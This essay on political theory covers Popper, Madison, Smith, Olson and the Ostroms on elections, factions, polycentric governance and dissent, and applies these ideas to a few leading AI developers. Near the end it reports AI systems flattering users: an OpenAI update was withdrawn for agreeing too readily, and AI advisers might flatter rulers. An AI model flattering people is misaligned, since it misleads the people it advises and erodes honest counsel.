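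The people a policy harms may also have no vote. Popper's criterion requires only that the ruled can dismiss their rulers, so much depends on who counts as the ruled. Popper noted that the citizens of democratic Athens were a minority of its inhabitants. The CORE Econ textbook's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* avoids this problem by requiring that virtually all adults can vote, in addition to requiring that the government leaves office if it loses an election.

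Switzerland shows both the problem and what neighbors can contribute. Swiss men could vote out their representatives long before Swiss women could vote in national elections. In 1959 about two thirds of the men who voted rejected women's suffrage, although women could already vote in Germany, Austria, France and Italy. In 1971 about two thirds accepted it. The neighbors' example was not enough for years, and the final decision still belonged to the male electorate that had refused. Extending the vote could not help future generations or animals in the same way, because they can't vote.

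In elections, voters also judge results more readily than values. Popper quoted the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that few people can make a policy but everyone can judge it. Popper thought that voters are qualified to judge because they have felt a policy's effects. That reasoning works for unemployment or a lost war, but much less well for a practice that harms foreigners or that voters do not regard as harmful. An election also covers hundreds of policies at once, so a voter who objects to one may still support the government because of the others.

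The most serious danger is that a power abolishes its elections. Popper held that no majority, however large, has the right to do this, but he knew that majorities have done it. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* objects that his definition doesn't help when the people who lose power believe in democracy and their successors don't. The successors can cancel the next election.

Outsiders can matter a great deal at that point. After Sparta imposed an oligarchy on Athens, Athenian democrats fled to Thebes, gathered a small force and marched home. They restored the democracy in 403 BCE, within about a year of losing it. The restoration was bloody and needed the consent of a Spartan king. But if Athens had been the only city in the world, the exiles would have had nowhere to gather.

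A rough calculation suggests how much a second power could help. Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance of ceasing to hold elections in any decade. If it is the only world power, with nobody outside to restore elections, it has a 63% chance of losing them for good within a thousand years. Now suppose there are two democracies, and if one fails, the other has a one-in-five chance each decade of helping its people restore elections. The chance that both are ever without elections at the same time is then only about 9% over the same period. The benefit shrinks if the same ideas or technologies tend to destroy both democracies together, and it disappears if the survivor would rather have a weak autocracy as a neighbor than a strong democracy.

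Peaceful removal lets people act to correct a mistake even when the ruler objects, which a rival power can't let them do. A rival can provide an outside view, a working alternative, a refuge, and a chance of recovery if peaceful removal breaks down. Two autocratic powers would therefore be a poor substitute for one good democracy in everyday politics. Over centuries, though, a lone democracy would risk losing peaceful removal for good, and a second power could greatly reduce that risk.

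## Many factions against few in Madison and Smith

Elections let a majority dismiss a bad ruler, but they don't stop the majority from oppressing everyone else. James Madison, who did much to design the United States Constitution, thought this was the great weakness of popular government. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, he argued that the remedy was a country with so many competing groups that an oppressive majority would rarely form.

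### Madison's argument

By a faction, Madison means a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that goes against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the whole community. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can remove the causes of faction. Abolishing liberty would do it, but that remedy is worse than the disease. Giving everyone the same opinions and interests is impossible, because people reason imperfectly, think in their own favor, and differ in ability and therefore in property.
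2. Legislators are parties to the disputes they settle. A law about debts sets creditors against debtors, and the larger side will probably win. Wise statesmen who could balance the two won't always be in office.
3. If a faction is a minority, the majority can outvote it. It may obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but it can't turn its plans into law.
4. A majority faction can. The only protection is to prevent a majority from having the same unjust motive at the same time, or to make it hard for them to act on it together. Conscience is no substitute, since it restrains people less as their numbers grow.
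5. A large republic provides both protections. "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests," Madison writes, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression. If it does, its members will have trouble discovering how many they are, and people with a dishonorable plan trust one another less the more of them it takes.

Madison also expected a large republic to elect better representatives, because it has more good candidates for each seat and a dishonest candidate has to fool more voters. He admitted that the opposite could happen, and that a representative with too many constituents knows too little about them.

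The arithmetic behind step 5 is the same as Condorcet's. Suppose a country consists of equal groups, each with an independent 0.4 probability of gaining from some injustice. The chance that most of them gain shrinks as groups are added, to about 2% with 101 groups. In the same way, adding judges to a jury makes the majority less likely to be right if each judge is usually wrong. But if each group gains with probability 0.6, the chance of an oppressive majority rises to about 98%. Extra groups also help much less if their interests are correlated.

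*The Federalist 51* (1788), better known for defending the separation of powers, also returns to factions. Madison says a hereditary ruler might protect a minority from the majority, but might also take the majority's side or turn against both. He considers a multiplicity of interests safer, and says it protects civil rights in the same way that a multiplicity of sects protects religious freedom.

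Madison meant many interests under one government. He thought that dividing the Union into smaller confederacies would make oppression easier, because each would contain fewer interests. He predicted that Rhode Island on its own would suffer so much from factious majorities that the factions themselves would soon call for a ruler independent of the people. His argument therefore favors a single large power over several small ones, provided it contains enough different interests.

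### Voltaire and Smith on the number of sects

Voltaire had made a similar remark about religion half a century earlier, after living in England. In *Sur les presbytériens*, the sixth of his letters on the English, he wrote that a single religion would bring a danger of despotism and that two would cut each other's throats, but that England had thirty, which lived happily in peace. (The number is in the French. The older English version, *Letters on the English*, has "such a multitude" instead.)

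Voltaire's thirty was hardly a careful count, and the sects were far from equal in size. The same letter calls the Anglicans and Presbyterians the two dominant sects in Great Britain. If those two had 45% of believers each and 28 others shared the remaining 10%, two believers chosen at random would belong to the same sect about 41% of the time, roughly as often as if there were two and a half equal sects. Something other than the number of sects, such as trade, may have kept the peace. Voltaire describes Jews, Muslims and Christians trading with one another at the Royal Exchange in London and using the word "infidel" only for bankrupts.

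Adam Smith gave a fuller explanation in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He was answering David Hume, who feared that preachers competing for followers would stir up hatred of every other sect. Hume proposed that the state pay the clergy a salary so that they would become lazy.

Smith replied that zeal is dangerous only where there is one sect, or two or three great ones whose teachers act together under strict discipline. With two or three hundred sects, or as many thousand, it would be harmless because none would be large enough to disturb the peace. Their teachers would also learn moderation, because they would have more adversaries than friends around them, whereas the teachers of a great sect see only followers. Smith thought the sects' small size would be enough even if their teachers did not become moderate. His example was Pennsylvania, where the law favored no sect, although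 he knew only by report that this had made people there more moderate.

### Preventing oppression and finding the answer

Religions that contradict one another can't all be true, so the peace Voltaire admired didn't depend on anyone finding the right answer. Smith hoped for more than peace. He expected the small sects to make concessions to one another until most arrived at a "pure and rational religion". But a sect that wants to get along with its neighbors has a reason to drop whatever they dislike, whether it is absurd or true, so one with slaveholding neighbors might have dropped its objection to slavery.

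Smith also complained that small sects were often "disagreeably rigorous and unsocial" in their morals, since their members watched one another and expelled offenders. He wanted the state to soften these morals by encouraging science, plays and dancing. But such rigor can help a group correct a mistake that other people tolerate. In 1776, for example, the Quakers of Philadelphia decided to expel members who kept slaves.

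Madison came closer to claiming that having many factions leads to right answers. He wrote that in the extended republic a majority coalition could seldom form on any principles except justice and the general good. The introduction to Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* gives the reasoning that people with widely different private interests will agree only on measures that are just. This doesn't follow, because three groups out of five can trade votes, give each of the three a subsidy and make the other two pay. Planters, shipowners and sugar refiners had different interests, and they could all agree to a trade that harmed enslaved Africans.

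Fragmentation blocks good laws as effectively as bad ones. If each group supports a needed reform with probability 0.4, the chance of a majority for it also falls to about 2% with 101 groups. Madison's list of "improper or wicked" projects includes canceling debts and dividing property equally, which some of his contemporaries would have called justice. When an injustice is already law, fragmentation favors keeping it, because only repeal requires a majority.

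The argument supports error correction indirectly. A majority that has trouble acting together will also have trouble silencing critics, so people who notice a mistake are more likely to remain free to say so. They still have to persuade a majority that it is a mistake.

### Slavery and protected minorities

The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Its Constitution barred Congress from stopping the import of slaves before 1808, gave slave states extra seats by counting three fifths of the enslaved, and required the return of those who escaped. In 1860 fewer than 400,000 Americans owned slaves, out of some 27 million free people. Madison had said that a majority could defeat such a minority by regular vote, but ending slavery took a civil war.

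Madison's scheme counts interests only if they belong to citizens. The enslaved had no votes to offer any coalition, so adding more groups of free people couldn't protect them. Many people who owned no slaves also profited from slavery or didn't want to risk the Union over it, so the slaveholding minority needed only to prevent a majority from forming against it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1956), in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, raised a more basic objection. He reconstructs Madison's idea of tyranny as any severe deprivation of a natural right, and points out that Madison never clearly says which rights are natural or which deprivations are severe. Madison and his contemporaries seem to have counted at least any curtailment of a natural right without the person's consent as tyranny. Slavery is tyranny by that test, but a slaveholder who thought of his slaves as property could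 say the same of emancipation. No one can use the definition to decide between these claims without first settling who has which rights.

Dahl also notes that the *Federalist* essays show acute fear of tyrannical majorities but little fear of tyrannical minorities. *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a review of his book on the blog Democracy Paradox, concludes that checks on the majority have often served the powerful. Its main example is the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision of 1857, which held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. A later post, *Thoughts on Robert Dahl’s Polyarchy* (2021), says much the same of the Senate and federalism.

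Madison came to share part of this worry. Dahl writes in *James Madison* (2005) that experience of the new government convinced Madison that the greatest threat came from a minority, and that the majority had to organize a political party to protect itself.

According to the student notes archived as Wikisum's *Dahl*, Dahl thought that if constitutional checks don't protect minorities, a consensus does. Most Americans share certain basic values, he argued, and political disputes take place among options those values already allow. This consensus can protect minorities well, but it can also keep a widely shared mistake off the agenda.

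### Small groups that organize easily

The economist Mancur Olson attacked step 3 of Madison's argument, the claim that voters can deal with a minority faction. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Suppose a tariff gives ten companies $100 million between them and costs 200 million consumers one dollar each. Each company gains $10 million, so it can afford lobbyists. No consumer will spend an evening fighting the tariff to save a dollar, even though consumers lose twice as much in total as the companies gain. Madison relied on the difficulty of organizing large numbers to restrain bad majorities, but that difficulty also keeps a majority from defending itself.

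Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), gives a reason to prefer a few large factions. A group with 1% of a country's income bears only about 1% of the damage its privileges do to the economy, so it gains from any privilege that costs the country less than a hundred times what the group receives. A group with half the income stops gaining once the cost is more than twice the benefit, which gives it more reason to care about the whole country.

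Olson and Madison worry about different kinds of harm, distinguished by who bears it. A large faction may hold back from doing damage that is spread over everyone, because it would also hurt itself. But if it can put all the harm on a minority, its size only makes it more dangerous. Moral errors such as slavery are mostly of the second kind, so Olson's case for large factions applies to them less than his warning about small ones.

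### Two parties in place of many factions

Madison's many interests now compete mostly through two parties. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that party loyalty has overwhelmed the rivalry between branches of government. A Congress has little reason to restrain a president of its own party. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites Watergate, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings as examples of a Democratic Congress checking a Republican president.

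Levinson and Pildes were writing about branches of government, but parties also weaken the argument about factions. Suppose 101 equal groups form two parties, of 51 and 50 groups. If the larger party votes as a bloc, whoever controls 26 of its groups controls the country with the support of about a quarter of the population. A minority faction can then pass laws that Madison thought the majority would defeat.

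How far this happens depends on party discipline. Brookings (2016) notes that Northern Democrats and moderate Republicans passed the civil-rights bills of the 1960s together, against Southern Democrats and Republican defenders of states' rights. These divisions within the parties helped correct an old injustice, although Southern senators still delayed the 1964 bill for more than two months. Brookings adds that such alliances have become rarer as each party has grown more uniform. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues, however, that scholars who stress competition between the parties underestimate the conflicts that remain within them.

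Loose parties also have a drawback. *Party Government Under the American Constitution* argues that when they combine with divided government, Congress has to make policy one issue at a time, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible, a problem Popper disliked.

### Without a common government

The thirty religions Voltaire described were all subject to one crown. According to the Voltaire Foundation's *Religion in eighteenth-century England*, he also approved of the state's control over the Church of England. Smith explicitly required the government to leave the sects alone and make them leave one another alone. Madison's factions need a majority in a shared legislature before they can do much harm.

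Independent states face no such requirement. The strongest can attack a neighbor without winning a vote, and if it is stronger than all the others combined, it makes little difference how many others there are. Having many governments also doesn't ensure many factions. The Holy Roman Empire had hundreds of territories and a weak central authority when the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but most of its rulers belonged to one of three great confessions, Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist. The war killed millions of people. (Dynastic rivalry mattered too, and Catholic France fought on the Protestant side.)

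One part of Madison's argument carries over. When there are more powers of similar strength, a coalition that wants to dominate the rest has to find and trust more partners. If each necessary partner can be relied on with probability 0.9, a coalition of three out of five holds together 73% of the time, and one of 26 out of 50 about 6% of the time. Conspiracy is easier among a few powers, as when Russia, Prussia and Austria, though rivals, agreed in 1772 to take parts of Poland. By 1795 nothing was left of it. With only two powers, there is no third to help the weaker one.

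Two leading states fall within the range Smith feared. The five leading AI developers are in a different position because they all answer to the United States government. Olson's objection is more relevant to them, since five rich companies can organize far more easily than the millions of people their decisions affect.

A large state can still meet Madison's conditions internally. Its many interests may protect its minorities, but they protect foreigners much less, because no domestic coalition needs foreigners' votes.

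## Overlapping authorities and institutional learning

A polycentric order has many formally independent centers of decision, which overlap and adjust to one another under shared rules, whereas Madison's factions compete for control of a single government. A resident of Los Angeles, for example, lives under a city, a county, a school district, a state and a federal government, and each decides some matters for itself. If one makes a mistake, another may notice it, try something different or overrule it.

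The idea of polycentricity came from the study of science. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was probably the first person to use the term, according to Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972). In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi imagined helpers who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If they divide up the pieces and work alone, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. If one person directs them all, the group is only as good as its director. They do best when everyone works in sight of the others, so that each piece placed shows the rest what to try next. Polanyi thought science works the same way. Nobody understands all of it, but each scientist can judge some neighboring fields, and chains of these overlaps connect astronomy with medicine.

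Polanyi believed that people can approach justice, too, only by trial and error, as Aligica and Tarko (2012) report in an article also called *Polycentricity*. But a bad law is harder to recognize than a jigsaw piece that doesn't fit, because it can seem just for generations. When that happens, people who watch one another closely may all copy the same mistake, as in the network models.

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Reformers at the time saw the many overlapping local governments as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into one large unit. Ostrom and his colleagues called this unit "Gargantua" and replied that overlap need not be wasteful, because different services work best at different scales. For example, the FBI and a town's police usually investigate different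 crimes.

### Shared rules as well as separate powers

Separate powers, however many, form a polycentric order only if they share rules. The five slave-trading powers of 1750 were independent, but an African enslaved by one of them could not take the case to another. Aligica and Tarko count anarchy as polycentric only if it is peaceful, because peace suggests that people accept some common rules even without a single enforcer.

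Federalism is one form of polycentric order. It divides authority between a central government and territorial ones, whereas a polycentric order can also include professional associations, private arbitrators and other bodies without a territory. A federation whose provinces only carry out the capital's orders wouldn't be polycentric.

Markets are another special case, in which people adjust to one another by responding to prices. Vincent Ostrom disagreed with critics who dismissed the 1961 paper as a market model. A household can't buy its own flood defenses, so somebody has to organize a body that can make everyone who benefits pay. But he admitted that the paper had neglected the rules such bodies would have to obey.

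Those rules need more than one center to enforce them. If a single body makes, interprets and enforces all the laws, expecting it to obey a constitution is like expecting someone to enforce a contract with himself. Vincent Ostrom concluded that a constitution can bind a government only if courts, legislatures and other authorities can each block some of what the others do. Citizens must also be willing to challenge an official act and accept the punishment if they lose. By his argument, each state needs several centers, however many states there are.

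### How such a system learns

Elinor Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, explained how overlapping authorities can learn. (She was a political scientist married to Vincent Ostrom, and she shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.) She treated every new policy as an experiment, because rules interact in too many ways for anyone to work out the best set in advance. With five options for each of seven parts of a rule system, there are already 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Suppose that several fishing districts share a coast under a regional government:

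1. Each district makes its own rules, using what its fishers know about local conditions. One closes its breeding grounds, while another shortens the season.
2. The districts compare their catches. A single authority that changed the rules everywhere at once would find it harder to tell whether a poor catch was due to the rules or the weather.
3. Districts copy what has worked elsewhere. They hear about it through trade, migration and associations of fishers.
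4. If one district's rules fail, most of the damage stays in its own waters, and the regional government can help it recover.
5. If local leaders keep the best fishing spots for their own families, the people they exclude can appeal to the regional government or its courts.

Elinor Ostrom illustrated the fourth step with a calculation. If each new policy has a one-in-ten chance of failing, a single authority has a one-in-ten chance of failing along the whole coast. With three independent authorities, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. The average amount of failure stays the same, and at least one authority fails 27% of the time, but it can then learn from the others. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, all three would fail about once in 52 times, according to the model used earlier for missed mistakes.

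Either a higher or a lower authority can be the better judge of a moral question. In 1954, Black families from Topeka, Kansas, and several other places won a United States Supreme Court ruling against segregated local schools. In 1854, Wisconsin's Supreme Court freed Sherman Booth, an editor whom federal officers had arrested for helping a man escape from slave catchers, and held the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. The United States Supreme Court overruled the Wisconsin court five years later. Nobody can know in advance which level will be right, which is a reason to give some authority to both.

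### Police departments and irrigation canals

The Ostroms and their colleagues tested the case for merging local governments by studying the police. Around Indianapolis, they compared neighborhoods with their own small police departments to very similar adjacent neighborhoods served by the large city department. They extended the work to Chicago and St. Louis, repeated it in Grand Rapids and Nashville, and drew on a survey of residents in 109 cities. According to Aligica and Tarko, places with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than places with only one or two large ones. The researchers found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighborhoods across several measures.

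Smaller departments were better at some tasks, but radio communication and crime laboratories were more efficient when a few producers served a whole metropolitan area. The best number of centers therefore depended on the task, even within one city.

These studies are better evidence about service than about justice. McGinnis (2016) reports in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* that people in more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their safety and with relations between the police and their community. But a suburb's residents may be satisfied with police who harass outsiders, and a survey of residents won't include the outsiders. Neighborhoods that kept their own police may also have differed from the others in ways that the researchers' matching did not account for.

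Elinor Ostrom later studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation water, which many people use and can deplete. Farmers often manage large irrigation systems in layers. Farmers on a small channel divide its water and may send a representative to the branch canal's committee, which may send a representative to a central committee. In the Chhattis Mauja system in Nepal, 44 branch canals have 177 shares between them. A branch with five shares receives 5/177 of the water, supplies 5/177 of the maintenance resources, and has five of the 177 votes.

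Such rules need monitoring. Of 43 irrigation systems that Elinor Ostrom discusses, the seven that didn't deliberately punish rule-breaking all performed poorly. In a study of 279 forest councils in India, the number of months for which a village hired a guard mattered more to the condition of the forest than anything else the researchers examined. Some farmers in South India also monitor the guard. They pay him in kind at harvest, when he has to collect his share from each of them, whereas a government guard receives the same wage however badly he does the job.

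Higher authorities may overlook what people below them have already learned. Engineers from the Asian Development Bank once recommended a large loan for a dam to irrigate Nepal's Chitwan valley. They hadn't noticed that the valley already had 85 irrigation systems run by farmers, most of whom were getting three irrigated crops a year.

### States as laboratories

In 1932, Louis Brandeis, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, gave the best-known statement of the argument for local experiments. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country." He wrote this in dissent, after the Court ended one such experiment by striking down an Oklahoma law that required ice companies to have a license.

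States that serve as laboratories for policy can also spread a moral mistake. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law for the compulsory sterilization of people whom officials considered unfit to have children. More than thirty states adopted such laws, and doctors sterilized over 60,000 people. In 1927 the Supreme Court rejected Carrie Buck's challenge to Virginia's law, with Justice Brandeis in the majority. The states had experimented, copied one another and allowed an appeal, but many of the officials, doctors and judges involved shared a prejudice. The states that never passed such a law at least limited the harm.

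Governments may also experiment too little. Like the agents in the network models, they can leave the risk to others. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in "Risk Taking and Reelection" (1980) that politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to do this, because they can lose the next election if an experiment fails.

A simple model shows how adding states can make this worse. Suppose that a reform has an even chance of working and is worth 20 to each state if it does. Trying it first costs 6, and copying a success is free. A lone state expects to gain 10 − 6 = 4 from trying the reform, so it goes ahead. With several states, waiting is worth 10 if somebody else tries it and nothing if nobody does. If they decide at the same time and can't agree on who should go first, each is indifferent between trying and waiting when there is a 40% chance that at least one of the others will try. With n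 states, the chance that anybody tries is then 1 − 0.6^(n/(n − 1)):

| States | Chance that at least one tries the reform |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 50 | 41% |

Real states differ, so a state with an especially bad problem may act without waiting for the others. A central government can also pay for the first trial.

Free riding can also affect which experiments states choose. In Steven Callander and Bård Harstad's model in "Experimentation in Federal Systems" (2015), districts choose policies that are less useful to other districts, to discourage them from waiting and copying. The experiments then differ so much that the districts learn too little from one another. Callander and Harstad suggest letting districts experiment first and having the central government impose a common policy afterward, so that the districts compete to have theirs chosen. This could work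 well for a tax system, but it would be risky for a moral question, because a uniform policy would remove the exceptions that might later show it to be wrong.

States do sometimes learn from each other's successes. Craig Volden's "States as Policy Laboratories" (2006) examined a children's health insurance program in which the federal government paid most of the cost and let each state design its own version. From 1998 to 2001, states were more likely to copy those that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. They also tended to copy states similar to themselves. Conditions favored learning in this case, since federal money reduced the cost of trying something new and the number of uninsured children was easy to measure.

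Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim's "Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States" (2022), which covers more than 700 policies, finds that political alignment has been the best predictor of which states copy each other's policies since 2000, whereas geographic proximity was the best predictor before then. If states copy mainly along party lines, the country may have closer to two independent sources of policy experiments than fifty.

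### Costs and conditions

McGinnis notes that polycentric systems require people to spend a lot of effort on organizing, and that people may not know which official to hold responsible for a bad result. Popper made the same complaint about coalitions. Established bodies often try to keep new ones out. Because somebody can block a decision at many points, change also tends to be gradual, which is a poor remedy for a grave injustice.

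A small unit can be easier for a few people to dominate. Elinor Ostrom warns of local tyrannies, in which a leader or elite changes rules only for its own benefit, especially where people can't easily leave. Local groups may also exclude people for characteristics they were born with. She expected larger governments to protect such people, but that works only if those governments don't share the local prejudice. The US Supreme Court, for example, allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck in 1927.

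Aligica and Tarko identify three conditions that all their examples of polycentric order meet. Centers must put their different opinions into practice, not just express them. Lower levels must make their own operational decisions, and the people subject to the rules must find them useful. By the first condition, a state with fifty outspoken critics but only one policy isn't polycentric.

In *Governing Complexity*, Carlisle (2018) gives a longer list of conditions for systems meant to adapt, part of a theory he developed with Rebecca Gruby. The conditions include ways to share lessons, hold decision-makers accountable and settle conflicts, as well as authority that covers the same area as the problem. Carlisle then studied a fishery in Palau that had moved from community management to a polycentric system. The new system didn't deliver all the expected advantages, partly because of shortcomings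 in its institutions. SESYNC, an American environmental research center, adds that such systems need adequate time and resources.

### Five AI powers and the bodies beneath them

These conditions require centers at several scales, with shared rules and real autonomy, but they don't set a minimum number. The five leading AI developers would be five centers at a single scale. They share American law, and each can act on its own judgment to some extent, as Anthropic did when it delayed Mythos. But people harmed by one developer can't appeal to another, trade secrets make it hard to compare results, and the cost of computing power keeps most newcomers out. Two dominant states would meet the conditions even less well, because no higher authority could enforce shared rules on both.

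Smaller bodies beneath these powers could provide some of what is missing. Hospitals, cities and trade unions could each decide how to use AI in their own work, compare the results and take disputes to court. They would have real autonomy only if the developers and the national government couldn't withdraw it at will. For example, a city that depends on a rented AI model to run its services can refuse an unwanted change only if it can keep the old version or switch to another supplier. A thousand cities that took advice from the same model would also share its blind spots.

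These bodies would also need monitors of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who would be more like the South Indian farmers' guards if the people who depend on their work, not the developers, decided whether to pay them.

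## Dissent inside a single power

A state with no rivals could still have critics at home. If they noticed its mistakes and could make it stop, it would not need critics abroad. How well this works depends on why the critics speak and what can happen to them afterwards.

- **Assigned dissent** comes from people whose job is to object. A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group favors, and a red team attacks a plan or a system as an enemy would.
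- **Authentic dissent** comes from people who believe what they say.
- **Protected dissent** comes from courts, opposition parties, newspapers and universities that the ruler can't lawfully silence.

The kinds overlap. A judge who writes a minority opinion usually believes it and also has a secure job.

### One ally, or a stubborn minority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student answered after several other people who were secretly working for Asch. On most trials, these people all gave the same wrong answer. Students who did the task alone almost never made a mistake, but students in the groups went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many errors.

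The ally helped even when wrong. When Asch had the dissenter give answers even further off than the majority's, the students' error rate still fell to 9%. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so any challenge frees people to disagree.

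When the ally joined the majority partway through, students began to conform about as much as if they had never had an ally, but some of his effect remained if he left the room instead. A ruler may therefore gain more by making a critic recant than by forcing him into exile.

Asch's students could already see which line was right, and an ally made it easier to say so. An ally helps less with a moral mistake that hardly anyone has noticed. In a 1969 study, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues tested whether a minority can change what others think they see. They showed blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.4% of the time. The figure was 1.25% when the two said it for only two thirds of the slides, and 0.25% in groups with no such minority. Consistency made a small minority more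 persuasive, but this minority was wrong, so the experiment is no evidence that stubborn critics usually lead people toward the truth.

### Critics who mean it

Organizations can't count on having a sincere dissenter, so many appoint someone to argue the other side. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups worked toward a consensus. Others split in two, and one half criticized the other half's plan until both could accept a revised version. The groups with critics made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments also found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticized an expert's plan than when nobody had.

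Nemeth compared role-played dissent with sincere dissent in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments were preprogrammed. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate used the same arguments as the sincere dissenter, but mostly led participants to think of more reasons for their original view.

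Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate believed, which might have explained the difference. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore told some participants that the advocate held the assigned position, told others that he held the opposite one, and told the rest nothing about his views. They also counted and graded the solutions participants proposed. The authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. Announcing that an argument is part of a role seems to weaken it, even if the speaker believes it.

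The writer Ozan Varol goes too far when he concludes from such research that appointing a devil's advocate "doesn't work" (Varol (2018)). In the business experiments an assigned critic improved the plan, whereas Nemeth measured how much the critic stimulated other people's thinking. An assigned critic can probably help a ruler find flaws in a plan he has already chosen, but a ruler who has never thought to question the plan's aim is more likely to need somebody who actually objects to it.

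### Official critics and their results

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official, the promoter of the faith, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II greatly reduced this role in 1983 and then canonized 482 people, more than all the popes of the previous four centuries combined. The same reform also halved the number of miracles a candidate needed, and about 340 of the 482 were Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese martyrs whom he canonized in just three groups. Many writers treat the increase as proof that the devil's advocate had been holding back weak cases, but it doesn't prove this, because it could have had other causes and nobody can check whether the new saints were less deserving than the old ones.

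The US State Department's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971, lets diplomats send objections directly to senior officials, who must reply and may not punish them. That April, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest by twenty American officials against their government's silence while the Pakistani army was massacring Bengalis. President Nixon didn't change his policy, partly because Pakistan was helping him contact China, and he had Blood recalled. American diplomats had recognized a grave moral error almost at once, but the massacres ended only in December, when a foreign power, India, invaded and defeated the Pakistani army. In 2017 around a thousand diplomats used the channel to oppose a ban on travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries, and the president's spokesman said they could "get with the program" or leave.

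Sincere critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its evidence on Soviet military aims. The organizers picked people who already thought the CIA was too complacent, and that choice largely determined the team's conclusion that it was. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist anyway.

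Israel set up a small, permanent review unit in military intelligence after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. Its intelligence chiefs had been convinced that Egypt wasn't ready for war and had explained away signs to the contrary. The unit argues against the prevailing assessment and can take its case to senior officials. It's hard to know how many errors it has prevented, but it did not prevent the surprise of October 7, 2023. According to the *New York Times*, an Israeli intelligence analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The army had assigned dissent from the unit and authentic dissent from the analyst, and still made much the same mistake as in 1973.

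### Whose permission a critic needs

All of these critics depended on the people they criticized. John Paul II could shrink the devil's advocate's role by decree because the office had existed only with papal permission. The main objection to relying on internal dissent is that it lasts only as long as the ruler tolerates it, whereas a rival power doesn't need the ruler's permission to exist.

The number of critics matters less when one ruler can silence them all. Suppose a power has enough critics that one would notice almost any mistake, but there is only a 50% chance that its ruler lets them speak. The chance of a public alarm is then about 50%, whether there are fifty critics or five thousand. With two such powers whose rulers decide independently, the chance that critics can speak in at least one is 75%, and with five it is 97%.

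The best reply is that courts and elections also bind rulers. In 1974 the US Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Nixon to hand over secret recordings. Nixon had appointed three of the justices who ruled against him. He resigned about two weeks later.

India's experience a year later supports both sides. In June 1975 a court in Allahabad annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Within two weeks her government had declared an emergency, jailed opposition leaders and begun to censor the press. The Supreme Court ruled four to one that prisoners could not challenge their detention, and she later passed over the lone dissenter when choosing a chief justice. But in 1977 she called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost. Voters could still remove her peacefully, but only because she had agreed to hold the election.

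Rivalry can also make a ruler less tolerant. In 1918 the American socialist Eugene Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech against the war with Germany. Governments at war or close to it often treat criticism as help for the enemy. A power without enemies would lose that excuse, though it could invent another, such as the danger of terrorism. If rivalry makes both rulers silence their critics at the same time, their decisions are no longer independent, and the 75% falls toward 50%.

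### AI that flatters and AI that argues

A sole ruler might get worse advice from AI than from people. Forethought worries that powerholders could withdraw into the company of powerless friends and flattering AI systems. AI developers can produce flattery without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it praised and agreed with users too readily. The company thought that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed. A ruler who rewards the answers he likes would be training his advisers to flatter him in the same way.

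A single ruler could also tell AI systems to argue against him. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", powerholders who have AI build the best case for every known human value system and then invent millions of new ones. Such a ruler might hear a wider range of moral arguments than any king with a human court. But Forethought guesses that only between one in ten thousand and one in ten powerholders would do this, so a single ruler probably wouldn't.

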